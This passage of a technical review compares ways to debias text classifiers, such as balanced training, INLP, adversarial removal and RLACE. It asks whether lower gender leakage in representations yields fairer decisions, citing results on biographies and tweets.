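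Stopping INLP early did not always help. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words and ignore sentence length. By the time its accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP was applied.

These tests are harsher than normal use because they keep the final classifier frozen. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it after the projection, which can compensate for mixed features if enough directions remain. But when the task and the attribute are correlated, any method that pushes leakage to 50% has to destroy task information, whether or not it uses probes to find the directions.

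Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a method leaves an already fair classifier fair. They also suggest imposing fairness on the predictions instead of the representation, because the goal is then easier to define.

### Balanced training against removal

Balancing the training data works on the predictions without trying to hide gender. Han and colleagues give men and women equal influence within each occupation by minimising

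L = Σ_y Σ_g (n_y / 2n) L_{y,g}

where n is the number of biographies, n_y the number in occupation y, and L_{y,g} the average loss for people of gender g in that occupation. With 80 male and 20 female surgeons, each man's biography counts 0.625 times and each woman's 2.5 times, so each gender contributes 50. The loss for female surgeons falls as the classifier gives them a higher probability of being surgeons, so the formula directly encourages equal true-positive rates.

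Another method is to delete biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women. This left only 37,000 of the 257,000 training biographies but gave 79.4% accuracy and a gap of 9.7 points, both better than the 75.7% and 13.9 points from weighting. Equalising only the total numbers of men and women had almost no effect, because the totals were already similar and the imbalance was within occupations.

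The next table compares balanced training with removal in *Balancing out Bias* and in *fairlib*. Each cell gives accuracy and the true-positive-rate gap. The gaps without removal differ between the studies, especially for tweets, so it is safest to compare results within a column.

| Method | Tweets, Han | Tweets, *fairlib* | Biographies, Han | Biographies, *fairlib* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% / 31.0 | 72.3% / 38.8 | 82.3% / 16.0 | 82.3% / 14.9 |
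| Balanced training | 74.0% / 21.5 | 75.4% / 12.3 | 79.4% / 9.7 | 83.8% / 9.5 |
| One adversary | 74.3% / 22.2 | 75.6% / 10.7 | 81.1% / 12.7 | 81.7% / 9.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% / 18.5 | 75.6% / 9.6 | 81.1% / 12.6 | 81.9% / 9.4 |
| INLP | 68.5% / 33.8 | 73.3% / 14.4 | 70.5% / 6.7 | 82.3% / 11.4 |

Once Shen and colleagues tuned both methods, balanced training did about as well as adversarial training. On biographies, balanced training had nearly the same gap and was about two points more accurate. On tweets, the adversarial methods had slightly smaller gaps. Tuning often mattered more than the choice between these methods. INLP widened the gap on tweets in the earlier study but cut it by more than half in the later one.

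Shen and colleagues ranked methods by their distance from perfect accuracy and a gap of zero. This gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of the gap, which some users may not accept.

Balanced training is also fast. In Han and colleagues' tweet experiment, it took 0.8 times as long as ordinary training, while training with one adversary took 36 times as long and training with the diverse adversaries took 109 times as long.

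These results are compatible with the claim of Wang et al. that balanced datasets are not enough. Wang's group measured how strongly image classifiers exaggerate gender patterns, Han's group measured unequal errors on text, and both found that balancing helped by some measures but left some bias. For the tweets, another ratio worked better than exact balance. When Han and colleagues reduced the weight of the stereotypical combinations of sentiment and dialect from 50% to 40%, the gap fell from 21.5 to 11.3 points and accuracy rose slightly to 74.5%.

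Combining balanced training with removal can help further, as it did for the photographs. On biographies, adding balanced training to INLP raised accuracy from 70.5% to between 73% and 74% and narrowed the gap from 6.7 points to under 6. But adding diverse adversaries to balanced training brought no improvement on the same data, with accuracy at 79.3% and a gap of 9.9 points.

Han and colleagues also tried the opposite of removal, giving the classifier the protected attribute as an input. Their model had one encoder shared by all groups and another for each group. On the skewed tweets, this widened the gap to 65.2 points. Adding balanced training narrowed it to 13.8, a smaller gap than with balanced training alone. When they instead adjusted how much each group's encoder contributed, the gap fell to 7.1 points, with 73.5% accuracy. The best versions require each person's group at prediction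 time, which may be impractical or unlawful.

### Whether less leakage means fairer decisions

Leakage and the error gap between groups can change independently. RLACE removed most linear leakage from fine-tuned BERT but barely changed the error gap. On tweets, diverse adversaries narrowed the gap but removed little of the leakage.

One reason is that leakage is an average over everyone, whereas a true-positive-rate gap may concern very few people. Suppose 2% of men and 2% of women are surgeons, and a classifier recognises every male surgeon but no female ones. The gap is 100 points, yet a probe that sees only the predictions can predict gender with just 51% accuracy, because predictions differ by gender only for surgeons, who are 2% of people.

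Another reason hiding the group may leave error rates unequal is that the best prediction from the same evidence may differ between groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that similar representations lead to similar overall error rates if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the labels contain little noise. In their census experiment, the parity gap fell by 16 points, but the difference in error rates hardly changed.

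Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, directly compared measures of leakage and of fairness in decisions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies and tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They measured leakage by compression, which is higher when a probe can encode the gender labels in fewer bits. For decisions, the table gives the correlation between an occupation's gender gap in true-positive rate and its share of women. The last column gives the same correlation after they froze the encoder and retrained the final layer on the original biographies.

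| Training biographies | Compression | Correlation | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Some repeated until balanced | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Some dropped until balanced | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Deleting words left the least gender information, but the errors still correlated with the gender make-up of occupations. Dropping biographies left far more gender information but weakened that correlation much more. It lowered the correlation to 0.15 even in a RoBERTa model with a frozen encoder, where the improvement must have come entirely from the final layer.

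The relation also depends on the task. Compression explained only 5% of the variation in the total true-positive-rate gap across the occupation models, but 82% in a second task, which was to identify the person a pronoun refers to in a sentence.

The effect of removal also varied by attribute in the Stack Exchange benchmark that Shao and colleagues published in 2026. On Stack Overflow, removing reputation with SAL narrowed the reputation gap from 8.6 to 0.2 points and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Removing country narrowed the country gap from 11.5 to 3.4 points and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing gender hardly changed the gaps on any forum, so removing the linear signal for an attribute does not always reduce the gap for that attribute.

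### Protection when others reuse the representation

The strongest reason to remove gender from a representation is that someone may reuse it. A company that shares its encoder cannot control how others train the layer on top. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on fewer, balanced biographies looked much fairer than the original until they retrained its final layer, which raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.70. Compression predicted bias better after this retraining, explaining 45% of the variation in the total gap, up from 5% before it.

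*The Birth of Bias*, a 2022 case study of gender in an English language model, also argues that removing gender information from a representation is likely to help with many later tasks, provided the model's behaviour depends on that representation. In the model it studied, changing the gender information in the input embeddings did change bias in a later task.

Complete removal also gives a guarantee that balanced training cannot. Zhao and Gordon show that a classifier's predictions can't differ more between groups than the representations it receives do. If the best possible probe identifies gender with only 55% accuracy on groups of equal size, no classifier that uses only this representation can have a parity gap above 10 percentage points, whatever its task. The guarantee does not limit true-positive-rate gaps in the same way, as the example with few surgeons shows. It also depends on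 the accuracy of the best possible probe, but researchers can test only the probes they train.

For privacy, leakage itself is the harm. If others can read the representations a hospital or company stores, equal error rates don't stop them from inferring a person's gender. Balancing can even make this easier, since repeating biographies doubled compression in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. Losing several points of accuracy may be worth accepting for privacy, but only if the method also defeats nonlinear probes. The methods with the smallest accuracy losses in the table mostly lack that evidence. Akbari and colleagues' results offer some hope that the loss will shrink, since Obliviator preserved more occupation accuracy on Llama and DeepSeek than on BERT.
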